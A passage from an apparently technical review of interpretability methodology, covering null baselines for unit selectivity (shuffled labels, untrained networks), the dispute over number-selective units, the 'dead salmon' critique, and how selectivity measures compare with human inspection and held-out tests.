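Units in an untrained network can carry class information, because random weights still pass on differences between images. Suppose one class consists of snow scenes with a brightness of about 0.8 and another of night scenes with a brightness of about 0.2. A filter whose nine random weights add up to 0.4 outputs 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 on an even patch of snow and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 on an even patch of night sky. This unit separates the two classes, and it would do so just as well on new photographs. The same can happen with less obvious classes, such as faces. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) found units that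 respond selectively to faces in networks with random weights.

The two controls test different null hypotheses. With shuffled labels, the null hypothesis is that a unit's activations are unrelated to the class. With an untrained network, it is that the trained units are no more informative about the class than units with random weights. If a screen selects far more units than it does with shuffled labels, but no more than it does in an untrained network, the selected units carry class information that the researcher can't attribute to training.

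The simplest way to make an untrained network is to draw new random weights. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, instead randomly permuted the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet. Permutation keeps the weight values that training produced and destroys only their arrangement, while new weights usually differ in both.

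A comparison between a trained layer and an untrained one has to use a property of the whole layer, such as the number of selected units or the highest score, because the individual units don't correspond. Unit 17 in one layer shares only its index with unit 17 in the other.

### The selectivity index of a null unit

The selectivity index compares the class with the highest mean to all the others. Even for a null unit, some class will have the highest mean by chance, so the index is above zero.

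Suppose there are ten classes, and a null unit's activations have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. With five images per class, each class mean has a standard error of 1/√5 = 0.447. If the class means are approximately normal, the highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard errors above the overall mean, at 1.688. The other nine average 0.924, so the index is about (1.688 − 0.924)/(1.688 + 0.924) = 0.29. The index falls toward zero with more images per class and rises with more classes.

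| Images per class | Index with 10 classes | Index with 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The index is much higher for null units that seldom fire. With ten classes of 100 images each, a null unit that has an activation of 1 on a random 1% of images and 0 on the rest is active on an average of one image per class. The class with the most active images usually has two or three, so the index is about 0.5. A layer can therefore have a higher average index than the layer before it only because its units fire less often.

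Shuffling the labels gives the right baseline for each unit, as long as the researcher picks the best class again in every shuffle.

### The dispute about number neurons

A dispute about units that respond to the number of objects in a picture shows how hard it can be to interpret these controls. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a convolutional network to classify ImageNet photographs and then showed it pictures with 16 different numbers of dots, from 1 to 30.

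A picture with more dots usually has a larger total dot area, so a unit could seem to respond to number when it responds to area. To control for this, Nasr and colleagues used three sets of pictures. In the first, all the dots had about the same radius. In the second, the total area and the spacing of the dots were the same for every number. In the third, the shapes varied, and for numbers above four the outline around the whole group stayed constant. They used seven pictures for each of the 48 combinations of number and set, or 336 in all.

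The screen used an analysis of variance with two factors, number and picture set. A unit counted as number-selective if it met two conditions:

1. The number of dots had a significant effect on its activation (p < 0.01).
2. Neither the picture set nor the interaction had a significant effect. (An interaction means that the effect of number differs between sets.)

In the last convolutional layer, 3,601 of 37,632 units (9.6%) met both conditions. Each unit had a preferred number of dots and responded less the further a picture was from that number, as neurons recorded from monkeys do. Nasr and colleagues then trained a small network to judge from these units alone whether two pictures had the same number of dots. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nasr and colleagues concluded that number detectors emerge as a by-product of learning to recognise objects.

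Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the screen with 5 to 100 pictures per combination. The share of selective units fell to about 2% with 20 pictures and to zero with 80. In an untrained network, 12.8% of units passed with the original seven pictures per combination, more than in the trained network, and this share also fell rapidly as they added pictures. They concluded that the original sample was too small for so many units, and that the trained network had no number sense.

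A small sample can't explain the result in this way. A valid test with a cut-off of 0.01 selects about 1% of null units whether there are 7 pictures per combination or 100. The number of units doesn't change that rate either. If all 37,632 units were null, about 370 would pass at any sample size, and Nasr and colleagues found almost ten times as many. (Activations that are far from normally distributed could make the p-values somewhat inaccurate, but a tenfold error would be surprising.)

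Only the second condition gets stricter as the sample grows. A non-significant effect may be absent, or the sample may be too small to detect it. Suppose a unit responds strongly to number and very slightly to the picture set, so that the variance between sets is only 1% of the variance among pictures of the same combination. The table shows how often this unit would pass if it had no interaction and its response to number were always significant.

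| Pictures per combination | Set effect is significant | Unit passes as number-selective |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 16% | 84% |
| 20 | 59% | 41% |
| 80 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The unit's response to number is the same in all three rows. If most of the selected units were also slightly sensitive to the size, spacing or shape of the dots, the share of units selected would fall towards zero in both trained and untrained networks, as Zhang and Wu observed.

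Another experiment by Zhang and Wu supports this explanation. They trained a network of the same design to report the number of dots in a picture. On new pictures like those in its training set, it was right 95.6% of the time, and 68.4% of the units in its last convolutional layer were number-selective. About 60% of the units still met the criterion when the test used 100 pictures per combination. Zhang and Wu then made the dot sizes vary 50% more than in training. The share of selective units fell steadily as they added pictures, reaching zero at 100 per combination. The network still reported the correct number for 64.2% of these pictures, about ten times the rate expected from guessing among 16 numbers. The layer must therefore have carried information about number even though none of its units met the criterion.

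The falling share therefore suggests that hardly any of the units respond to number alone, but it doesn't show that they ignore number. To test this directly, a researcher could replace the second condition with a limit on effect size. For instance, the picture set could be required to explain less than a tenth as much variance as the number of dots, with a confidence interval that stays below that limit. More pictures would then make the answer more precise without pushing the share towards zero.

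The similarity to monkey neurons is also weaker evidence than it looks. Nasr and colleagues used the same pictures to choose each unit's preferred number and to draw its response curve. Even a null unit has its highest mean response at some number, so averaging null units with the same preferred number would produce a peak there. Chance alone wouldn't produce the gradual decline on either side, but Zhang and Wu found monkey-like curves in untrained networks too.

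### Later studies of trained and untrained networks

The result for the untrained network remains a serious problem for the original claim, because it means that units can pass the screen without training on photographs. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (Nasr and Nieder, 2021), by two of the original researchers, confirmed this using the same criterion on pictures with zero to four dots. In the trained network, 10.47% of units passed, compared with an average of 16.91% in untrained networks over 100 sets of random weights.

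Nasr and Nieder used 600 pictures, or 40 per combination. With 40 per combination, Zhang and Wu had found a share of at most about 2% in the trained network. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because they used different numbers of dots and Nasr and Nieder added random noise to the units. Without noise, every empty picture would have produced identical activations. Noise increases the variance among pictures of the same combination, which makes small differences between picture sets harder to detect, so the noise alone could let more units pass.

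Nasr and Nieder found that more of the selected units preferred the lowest or highest number in untrained networks than in trained ones, which suggests that the activation of these units simply rises or falls with the number of dots. The selected units' responses were also more variable in the untrained networks, with an average standard error of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.043 after training. Nasr and Nieder concluded that the untrained network represents number, but in a less mature form.

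Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, again found that an untrained network had more selective units than a trained one. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, 7.7% of units passed before training and 5.7% after, although the trained units were more sharply tuned. Given the layer's activations for two pictures, a linear classifier identified the one with more dots with 84.5% accuracy before the network was trained and 85.4% after.

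The difference between the trained and untrained networks was clearer on a harder task. Cho and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell which of two pictures of black and white dots had the higher proportion of white dots. In some pairs, that picture had fewer white dots, so a classifier that relied on the count would give the wrong answer. On these pairs, accuracy was 49.9% with the untrained network, no better than guessing, and 60.6% with the trained one.

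They then looked for the directions in which a layer's activations change when only the number of dots or only the proportion changes. In all 12 architectures they tested, the directions for number and proportion were further apart after training, which made it easier to read one quantity without interference from the other. The share of selective units didn't reveal this change. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* also reports that groups of units represent number in realistic scenes differently in trained and untrained versions of AlexNet, and attributes the difference to experience with richly structured pictures.

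### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that false discoveries of this kind are common in interpretability research. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ostensibly asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found small regions of its brain where the signal had a statistically significant relationship to the photographs. The researchers had tested a very large number of regions without correcting for the number of tests.

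The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a complete analysis returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its first example is a version of BERT with random weights. The paper tests whether various combinations of each layer's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlate with positive or negative sentiment, and many do at p < 0.05. This is the easy case because, according to the paper, these weak correlations should disappear after a correction for multiple testing.

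A correction doesn't help when the effect is real but doesn't come from training. The paper therefore proposes a test that compares the trained network with randomised versions of it. The test uses the same p-value formula as label permutation, with randomised networks in place of shuffled labels, so with 20 randomised networks the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Three experiments use this test, each with 100 randomised networks. They use probes, simple models that predict a label from all the activations in a layer rather than from one unit at a time.

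In the first, the probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from BERT's activations. Probes on every layer of the trained network did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised networks. A randomised BERT still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence reflects which words it contains, and a probe can learn that the vector for "terrible" goes with negative reviews. Training may still have added information about sentiment, since the trained network's advantage grew clearly in the later layers, though it didn't reach significance.

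In the second experiment, the probes predicted each word's part of speech. Only the probes on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised networks, and this margin was much smaller than their margin over always guessing the most common answer. According to the paper, the other layers also contain this information. Much of it is already available from the word's identity and survives a pass through random layers.

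The third experiment used a small language model, Pythia-160M, to predict latitude and longitude from place names. The randomised versions kept the trained word vectors and had random weights only in the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. After the final layer, the randomised networks' activations explained about 38%, while the trained network's explained slightly more than the word vectors alone. This control separates what the layers add from what the word vectors already contain, which randomising the whole network wouldn't do.

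*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards such tests as a minimum. It is more concerned that incompatible explanations can fit the same data equally well. For instance, comparing the unit in the earlier example with randomised networks, however many, would not show whether it responds to politicians or to people in general. The paper recommends that researchers state exactly what they want to explain, report the uncertainty, compare the result with suitable controls and list any remaining alternative explanations.

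It exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses rather than testing them. A screen is exploratory as long as researchers use it only to choose which units to inspect. Once they report that 9.6% of a layer is number-selective, or that training produced the selected units, the claim needs these controls.

The problem extends to sparse autoencoders. The paper cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who found apparently interpretable latents in transformers with random weights. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a latent could respond to a single word and look clear to a person reading its top examples, even if the transformer had learned nothing. A clear description of a latent is therefore not enough to show that it reflects something the model learned.

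### A control procedure

A researcher can combine both controls as follows:

1. Decide on the measure, pooling method, thresholds and correction for multiple testing. Run the screen and record the number of selected units and all the scores.
2. Shuffle the labels and run the entire screen again, including any choice of the best class. If the inputs are tokens or video frames, shuffle between whole texts or videos. Repeat this at least 100 times.
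3. Make at least 20 untrained networks, each with different random weights, and run the screen on them with the real labels. To screen latents, train a new autoencoder on each network.
4. Repeat step 3 with weights permuted within each layer. For a language model, also try keeping the trained word vectors and randomising only the layers above them.
5. Run steps 1 to 3 on a quarter and on half of the inputs. If the share of selected units falls as the sample grows, check whether the criterion requires some effect to be non-significant.
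6. Mix some of the highest-scoring units from the untrained networks into the shortlist, and have someone inspect all of them without knowing which are which.

Suppose a screen of 4,096 units with an uncorrected cut-off of 0.01 selects 600. With shuffled labels it selects 41 on average, as the cut-off predicts, so most of the 600 probably carry class information. In 20 untrained networks, the same screen selects between 350 and 520 units each. The trained network has more than any of them, which gives a p-value of 0.048, but every untrained network has more than half as many selected units as the trained one.

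The trained and untrained networks may differ more at the highest scores. For example, 60 units in the trained network might have an AUC above 0.9, compared with five among all 81,920 units in the untrained networks, or about one for every four untrained networks. Those 60 would be the better ones to inspect first if the aim is to find out what the network has learned.

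## Whether the measures agree with each other and with human inspection

Two screens that pass these controls can still produce different shortlists because they use different measures. Gale and colleagues showed how large the differences can be by scoring the same AlexNet units in several ways. They used the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. They recorded 233 channels in conv5, the last convolutional layer, and 2,738 units in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7, the two hidden layers after it.

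### Several measures on the same units

In fc7, 1,487 units (two thirds of those recorded) had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 among the 60 images that activated them most strongly. No unit in any of the three layers had a recall at perfect precision above 0.08. Unit 255 in fc7, which reached 0.08, had a selectivity index of 0.90 and a precision of 0.97. Nearly all of its top 60 images showed Monarch butterflies, but at least one image of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch butterfly images did.

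Across all units, the selectivity index and precision had the highest correlation of any two of four measures, at 0.38. Maximum informedness had a correlation of 0.15 or less with each of the others. Unit 31 in fc7 had the highest selectivity index of any hidden unit, 0.94, yet at most 11 of the 100 images that activated it most strongly belonged to the class for which it had this score.

A unit can have a high selectivity index even if few of the images that activate it belong to the class. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 on 10% of a class, 10 on 0.5% of all other images, and zero otherwise. The two means are 1 and 0.05, so the index is 0.95/1.05, or about 0.90. If the class has 720 images and there are 720,000 others, the unit is active on 72 images of the class and 3,600 others, so only about 2% of the images that activate it belong to the class.

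The index also did little to identify which class a unit preferred. In fc7, the average index was 0.848 for a unit's best class and 0.831 for its second best. Unit 0 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly was orangutans, at 14%.

### How a rare class affects the result

Unit 1199 in fc6 has a selectivity index of 0.92. Its precision is 0.98, because 59 of the 60 images that activate it most strongly show Monarch butterflies. This is well above the precision of 0.75 that earlier researchers used as the cut-off for an "object detector". But those 59 images are less than 5% of the 1,241 Monarch butterfly images in the dataset. The others are spread over the whole range of activations, and 72 of them do not activate the unit at all.

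One butterfly unit has a maximum informedness of 0.82, and another, unit 3290, has the highest in the study, 0.91. Gale and colleagues report that for both units, over 99% of the images that produced activations above the best threshold showed something other than a Monarch butterfly. They concluded that even the most selective units were poor object detectors.

Much of that 99% comes from how rare the butterflies are. An informedness of 0.91 means that recall and specificity add up to 1.91. Recall can't exceed 1, so specificity is at least 0.91, and at most 9% of the 720,295 other images are above the threshold. That is about 64,800 images, compared with at most 1,241 butterflies. Other classes can therefore make up as much as 98.1% of the images above the threshold, even when the unit excludes 91% of their images and misses no butterflies.

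This is an upper limit, because a lower recall would require a higher specificity. The published figure of over 99% exceeds it by more than rounding of the 0.91 can explain. For unit 1199 the limit is 98.7%, because the 72 butterflies at zero keep its recall to 0.94 or less. The published figure therefore seems slightly too high for both units.

The next table applies the same recall of 1 and specificity of 0.91 to classes of different sizes.

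| Class's share of the dataset | Share of images above the threshold that belong to other classes |
|---|---|
| 0.17% (the Monarch butterflies) | 98.1% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 50% | 8% |

The unit separates the class from other images equally well in every row. On a test set with equal numbers of butterflies and other images, 92% of the images above the threshold would be butterflies.

The effect of the base rate doesn't refute the conclusion about object detectors. Gale and colleagues suggest that a detector should, at some threshold, respond to most of the class and respond to the class more often than to anything else. Whether a unit meets this standard depends on the mix of images in the dataset, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. To meet it for butterflies, even a unit with a recall of 1 would need a specificity above 99.8%. But because of the base rate, the percentage of false alarms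 can't be compared between datasets. Neither can the recall of 0.08 at perfect precision, because a single image among 720,295 can determine it. The 72 butterflies for which unit 1199 has zero activation are a more direct sign of its limits, since its activation for them would be zero in any dataset.

### A lower standard for a shortlist

A unit can be worth inspecting even if it isn't a detector. Of the 60 images that activate unit 1199 most strongly, 59 show Monarch butterflies, whereas 60 random images from this dataset would contain 0.1 on average. Anyone who looked at the top 60 would quickly suspect that the unit has something to do with these butterflies. They could then test this on the rest of the class, and would find that the unit responds to something more common in Monarch butterflies than elsewhere, which is how Gale and colleagues interpret it.

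Another reason to set a lower standard is that a researcher may never look at a good unit that the screen rejects, whereas inspecting an uninformative unit wastes about five minutes. But the standard can't be so low that most units pass. Inspecting the 1,487 units in fc7 with a selectivity index above 0.9 would take 124 hours, compared with 70 minutes for the 14 with a precision above 0.9.

A unit can also respond to a class far more than chance predicts without an inspector noticing. Gale and colleagues examined units in two other image classifiers that earlier work had labelled as bus detectors using Network Dissection, which measures how closely the region where a channel is active overlaps with the outlines of objects in an image. Buses appeared in 300 of the 100,000 test images, so a random sample of 100 would contain 0.3 on average. Among the 100 images that activated the best unit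 most strongly, 58 showed buses, which an inspector would notice. Several other units had about five, or about 17 times the chance level, but a person who saw five buses in 100 pictures would probably not name the unit after them.

In GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, one unit had the highest overlap score for buses, but none of the 100 images that activated it most strongly were labelled as buses. Its average activation was still about three times higher on buses than on other images. Some of those 100 images may have contained buses anyway, because ImageNet gives each image only one class.

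### What people saw in AlexNet's units

Gale and colleagues also asked people to interpret the units. For each unit, an image generator used activation maximisation to produce 100 pictures that activated the unit strongly. Five or six people looked at each panel of 100 pictures and said whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it. There were 3,299 panels, 995 of them from the output layer, where each unit represents one class.

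A unit counted as consistently readable if at least 80% of its viewers answered yes. For these units, the researchers compared the names people gave with the class of the unit's strongest image and with the class that had the highest selectivity index.

| Layer | Panels | Consistently readable | Name matched strongest image | Name matched selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 256 | 4.3% | 34.1% | 0% |
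| fc6 | 2,048 | 3.1% | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| Output | 995 | 59.3% | 95.4% | 94.6% |

The last two columns suggest that the selectivity index is a poor guide to what a person will see. For unit 183 in conv5, people saw dogs, and the photograph that activated the unit most strongly was of a flat-coated retriever, but the index picked out computer monitors. But the conv5 percentages are very uncertain, because 4.3% of 256 units is only 11.

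The low share of readable hidden units is harder to interpret. About 40% of output units also failed the test, although each was trained to recognise one class. If the test missed the same share of hidden units that respond to an object, the true figures would be about 7% for conv5 and 5% for fc6. People were also told to answer no if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a unit that responded to stripes would have counted as unreadable. The pictures were artificial, while most inspectors look at real inputs, and people found real images easier to interpret in experiments that compared the two.

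### Rankings in language models

Researchers who study language models often judge a ranking of neurons by training a probe on only the highest-ranked ones. If the probe predicts the label accurately, they consider the ranking good. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point out that accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the ranking. They compared three ways to rank the 768 neurons in a layer of a multilingual version of BERT:

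1. Train a linear probe on all the neurons and rank them by the size of their weights.
2. Add one neuron at a time, always choosing the one that most improves a probe that assumes normally distributed activations.
3. Rank neurons by the absolute difference between their class means, without any probe. With more than two classes, add up the differences for all pairs.

The labels were grammatical properties such as tense, gender and number. With nine languages and three layers, there were 156 combinations of language, property and layer.

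The rankings agreed more than chance would predict, but the overlap was often far from complete. Three random lists of 100 neurons out of 768 would share 1.7 on average, and the three rankings' top 100s shared more than that in every combination. The linear weights and the difference in means usually agreed most with each other. The difference in means was also the most consistent between languages. For example, its lists for number in Spanish and in French shared 70 neurons, while two random lists would share 13 on average.

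Antverg and Belinkov paired each ranking with both probes and added reversed and random rankings to separate the ranking's effect from the probe's. In almost half the combinations, the real rankings did best and the reversed ones worst, as expected. In the rest, one probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own best neurons. A researcher who compared each method only with its own probe would have mistaken the probe's advantage for a better ranking.

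The probe that assumes normal distributions often did best by memorising words. It also learned to predict labels that the researchers assigned to words at random, so its accuracy didn't depend only on grammatical information. In other combinations it did badly because few informative neurons had normally distributed activations.

A fair comparison of the rankings uses the same probe for each. With the linear probe, the second ranking was better than the linear weights for small sets of neurons and worse for large ones. The difference in means usually came third, but in most cases changing its top neurons altered the model's predictions more than changing the top neurons from the other rankings.

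Even this comparison measures how useful a set of neurons is, but an inspector looks at neurons one by one. The second ranking tends to skip a neuron that repeats information from an earlier one, so two neurons that are equally easy to interpret can rank far apart. The difference in means doesn't penalise repetition, but it favours neurons with large activations because it isn't divided by the spread of those activations.

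### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

A measure also has to match a unit with the right label. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated a label that is too narrow by removing half of the positive labels at random, and one that is too broad by adding positive labels to random inputs until there were twice as many. The score should fall in both tests, and they counted a fall only if it was more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

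The earlier dog unit shows what the tests detect. It is on for exactly the 100 dogs (50 of them poodles) in a set of 10,000 pictures. Suppose the set contains 200 animals in all. The first three columns of numbers give the unit's score for each label, and the last two give the share of real units whose score fell in the tests.

| Measure | "Dog" | "Poodle" | "Animal" | Fell with half the labels | Fell with twice the labels |
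|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision among active inputs | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 98.7% | 0% |
| AUC | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 | 52.8% | 100% |
| Difference in means | 1 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Informedness | 1 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 64.2% | 99.5% |
| Average precision | 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation with the label | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

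Precision doesn't distinguish "dog" from "animal", because every picture that activates the unit shows an animal. Informedness and the difference in means, like the AUC, hardly distinguish "dog" from "poodle", and the rarer the class, the closer the two scores. Correlation and F1 are clearly lower for both "animal" and "poodle" than for "dog".

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on units with a known function, such as output units. They scored and ranked every pair of a unit and a label, then checked whether the correct pairs came first. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation scored 0.88, F1 0.81, informedness 0.81, the AUC 0.76, the difference in means 0.70 and average precision 0.69. Average precision scored lowest although it did well in the label tests, perhaps because its baseline depends on the size of the class.

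Correlation is therefore a good choice for deciding which of several labels fits a shortlisted unit. It may not be the best choice for making the shortlist, because hidden units are rarely as simple as output units. Correlation also needs a representative sample of inputs. Taking half of the sample from the unit's strongest inputs is a common way to save effort, but with such a sample the score fell for only 60% of units in the test with twice the labels.

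The same weakness affects human inspection. Oikarinen and colleagues show that asking people whether a unit's strongest images fit a description measures precision, with people supplying the labels. An inspector who sees only these images can't tell whether the unit fails to respond to many others that fit the description.

### Which statistics predict an inspector's judgement

A high score for separating classes doesn't guarantee that people will recognise what a unit responds to. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, studied ten units in a version of CLIP, each linked to a concept such as fire or puppies. The units' class separation scores, computed from Cohen's *d* and converted to the AUC scale, were between 0.999 and 1.000. Bocini measured human recognition by asking 110 people to name the main thing in photographs, distorted versions of them and artificial images generated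 to activate the units. The share of strongly activating images in which people recognised the concept ranged from 0.20 for puppies to 0.87 for fire.

In these results, the AUC stops being informative about human recognition near the top of its scale. The ten units were chosen for their high selectivity, so the results can't show whether the AUC predicts recognition among ordinary units. The recognition score is also limited because it depends on the words people choose. Someone who sees Arabic letters may answer "writing", which could help explain the Arabic-letter unit's score of 0.25.

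Bocini also averaged class separation with two other scores, one for robustness to distortion and one for effect on the network's output. He reports a rank correlation of 0.33 between this average and human recognition (p = 0.35), and says the average explains 20 percentage points more variance than class separation alone. This is weak evidence, since he tested only ten units. However, the scores in the thesis's results table give a rank correlation of only 0.09, and by those scores the average explains less than 1% of the variance in human recognition.

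The similarity of a unit's strongest images is a more promising predictor. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used data from an earlier experiment in which people saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new images would also activate it. Klindt and colleagues replaced the person with a program that chose the new image most similar to any of the nine strongest. The program measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the patterns that a trained image network detects in two pictures.

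The program predicted people's choices with an AUC of up to 0.71 in the early layers of ResNet-50, and less accurately in later layers. This is probably because early units respond to colours and textures, which LPIPS captures well, while two photographs of the same kind of object can look quite different. Based on this result, Klindt and colleagues score a unit by the average similarity between the five images that activate it most strongly. The score requires no labels or participants (the original experiment cost $12,000), but they didn't compare it directly with people's accuracy for each unit.

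Another predictor is whether a neuron has a counterpart in a separately trained network. Gurnee and colleagues found that such neurons in GPT-2 were usually easy to interpret. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied this in larger models. They counted two neurons as shared if each was the other's closest match, by correlation, in the other model. For image models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated a neuron, with maps of where the neuron responded, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. At each model size, they used five sets of 100 shared neurons and five sets of other neurons.

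In all three families of image models whose neurons GPT-5.4 judged, the percentage judged to have a single feature rose with model size among shared neurons and fell among the others. The gap between the two groups depended little on how many images GPT-5.4 saw, but it judged fewer neurons to have a single feature when it saw more images. Percentages of "interpretable" units from studies that show different numbers of images are therefore not comparable.

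Dravid and colleagues didn't compare these judgements with people's, but they did test whether GPT-5.4 could pick out, from ten images it hadn't seen, the five that activated a neuron. It classified 79% of the images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the other five images came from the half that activated the neuron least. It also doesn't directly check the judgement that a neuron has only one feature.

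Of these statistics, image similarity has the most direct evidence from people, though only for early layers. Two studies support the use of a match in another network. Precision among the strongest images should also predict what an inspector concludes from the same images, but neither Gale and colleagues nor the other studies tested this on hidden units. The selectivity index performed poorly in the one comparison with people. A fair test of the AUC would need units with a wide range of scores.

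An inspector's judgement can be a poor guide to how a neuron behaves on other inputs. Dravid and colleagues chose two neurons from the same layer of Pythia-6.9B, one shared and one not. A language model had labelled the text passages that activated each neuron most strongly as related to JavaScript. They then used each neuron to try to find the JavaScript functions in a collection covering six programming languages, taking the functions with the highest average activation until they had as much text as the real JavaScript set. Selecting with the shared neuron recovered almost the whole set, with an F1 of 0.98. Selecting with the other gave an F1 of 0.09, barely above the 0.06 from random selection, and often returned code in PHP, another language common on websites.

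## Screens confirmed on held-out data

An inspector can describe a unit only from the inputs they have seen, so researchers often test a shortlisted unit on inputs that were not used to select or describe it. They call a unit that passes "confirmed" or "validated", but these words can refer to three different results.

Suppose a screen selects a unit for the class "beach", and an inspector decides from its strongest images that it responds to sand. With new photographs, a researcher could check:

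- whether the unit is more active on beaches than on other scenes, which would confirm the difference between classes
- whether it is more active on pictures with sand, including deserts and building sites, than on pictures without sand, which would confirm the description
- whether a classifier that uses the unit can recognise beaches, which would confirm that the unit is useful for prediction.

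A unit that actually responds to blue sky would probably separate beaches from other scenes and help the classifier, but it would fail the test with sand. A unit that responds to sand would pass, but the classifier might do just as well without it if many other units in the layer also respond to sand.

### A difference between kinds of image

In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) looked for neurons that respond to speckle, the grainy noise that appears in radar images when echoes from many small objects interfere. They studied SARMAE, a model that learned to fill in hidden parts of radar images. Its encoder has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all.

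The researchers recorded every neuron's response to 4,200 images, which included smooth and detailed scenes, several kinds of speckle and other grainy textures. They ranked the neurons in four ways and took three per layer from each ranking, so at most 144 neurons (0.4%) went on to manual interpretation. A neuron counted as selective if it responded more strongly to its preferred kind of image than to the most similar other kind, by at least 0.05 on a scaled measure, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was above zero. By this standard, 38 neurons were selective for speckle.

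Comparing speckle with its closest alternative is a stricter test than comparing it with everything else, because a neuron that responds to any grainy texture would fail. Chance is also unlikely to explain the result. If all 144 neurons responded equally to both kinds of image, only about four would have an interval above zero on images not used for the ranking.

The count doesn't show how common such neurons are, because the researchers chose the candidates for their strong responses. It also doesn't show in which layers these neurons are most common, because the researchers took the same number of candidates from every layer.

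When Singh and Krishna hid three quarters of each image, as they did in their later experiments, 36 of the 38 neurons still met the criterion. Speckle has both a characteristic spatial pattern and a lopsided distribution of brightness, with a long tail of very dark pixels. To test these separately, the researchers gave speckle's brightness values to another texture without changing that texture's spatial pattern. The median response was 1.05 to this mixture and 1.02 to real speckle, but only 0.72 to a version with a symmetric distribution. At fine grain, 37 of the 38 neurons responded more strongly to both real speckle and the mixture than to the symmetric and mirrored versions. "Speckle" is therefore too narrow a description for most of them, since they respond to the lopsided brightness values even without the spatial pattern.

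On real radar images, 25 of 27 predictions about the neurons' responses held, and the other two comparisons were ties. The researchers also ran a stricter check, not planned in advance, which required every kind of image that should activate a neuron to produce a higher average response than every similar kind that should not. Only 18 of the 38 neurons passed this check.

### Descriptions in terms of texture

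In their study of farm photographs, Dalal and colleagues tested descriptions rather than differences between the classes. They used five datasets of crops, weeds and flowers, and took patches of 20 × 20 pixels from five places in each photograph. For each of the 25 combinations of dataset and patch location, they screened 12 layers, three from each of four image classifiers. The screen used 70% of the patches:

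1. Drop the quarter of the channels in each layer with the lowest variance.
2. Keep the 100 remaining channels whose activations correlate most strongly, whether positively or negatively, with the network's confidence in its prediction.
3. Of these, keep the 50 with the highest variance.

This selection does not use the class labels. If the network is about as confident on one of the 11 classes in the sugarcane dataset as on the others, a channel active only on that class will have a correlation with confidence close to zero, and the screen will probably drop it. A channel that responds to sharp focus could pass if the network is more confident on sharp patches.

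The researchers then used a program to search for a description of each selected channel. The program compared patches that activated the channel to at least 80% of its maximum with patches that activated it above zero but to at most 20% of the maximum. It looked for a logical expression that was true of the strong patches and false of the weak ones, a method called concept induction. The expressions refer to measurements of texture, edges and other visual properties, each divided into ranges. One might state that a measure of striped texture lies between 0.105 and 0.150. A person looking at the patches might not notice such a property.

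The researchers tested the expressions on the other 30% of the patches. For each expression, they compared the channel's activations on patches that fitted it with those on patches that did not. An expression passed if a one-sided Mann-Whitney test gave a p-value below 0.05 and Cliff's delta was at least 0.33. Cliff's delta compares every fitting patch with every non-fitting patch, and is the share of pairs in which the fitting patch has the higher activation minus the share in which it has the lower one. It equals 2 × AUC − 1, so a delta of 0.33 corresponds to an AUC of 0.665.

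| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| **Channels, for each dataset and patch location** | |
| All channels in the 12 layers | 11,008 |
| After dropping the lowest quarter by variance | 8,256 |
| After ranking by correlation with confidence | 1,200 |
| After ranking by variance | 600 |
| **Pairs of a channel and a type of measurement, over all 25 combinations** | |
| All pairs | 105,000 |
| The program found an expression | 77,027 |
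| The expression could be applied to new patches | 60,941 |
| Both groups had at least three held-out patches | 48,013 |
| p-value below 0.05 | 22,332 |
| Cliff's delta also at least 0.33 | 13,164 |

The paper describes no correction for the 48,013 tests. If no expression were related to its channel, about 2,400 pairs would still have a p-value below 0.05. The study found 22,332 such pairs, so chance probably accounts for at most about 11% of them.

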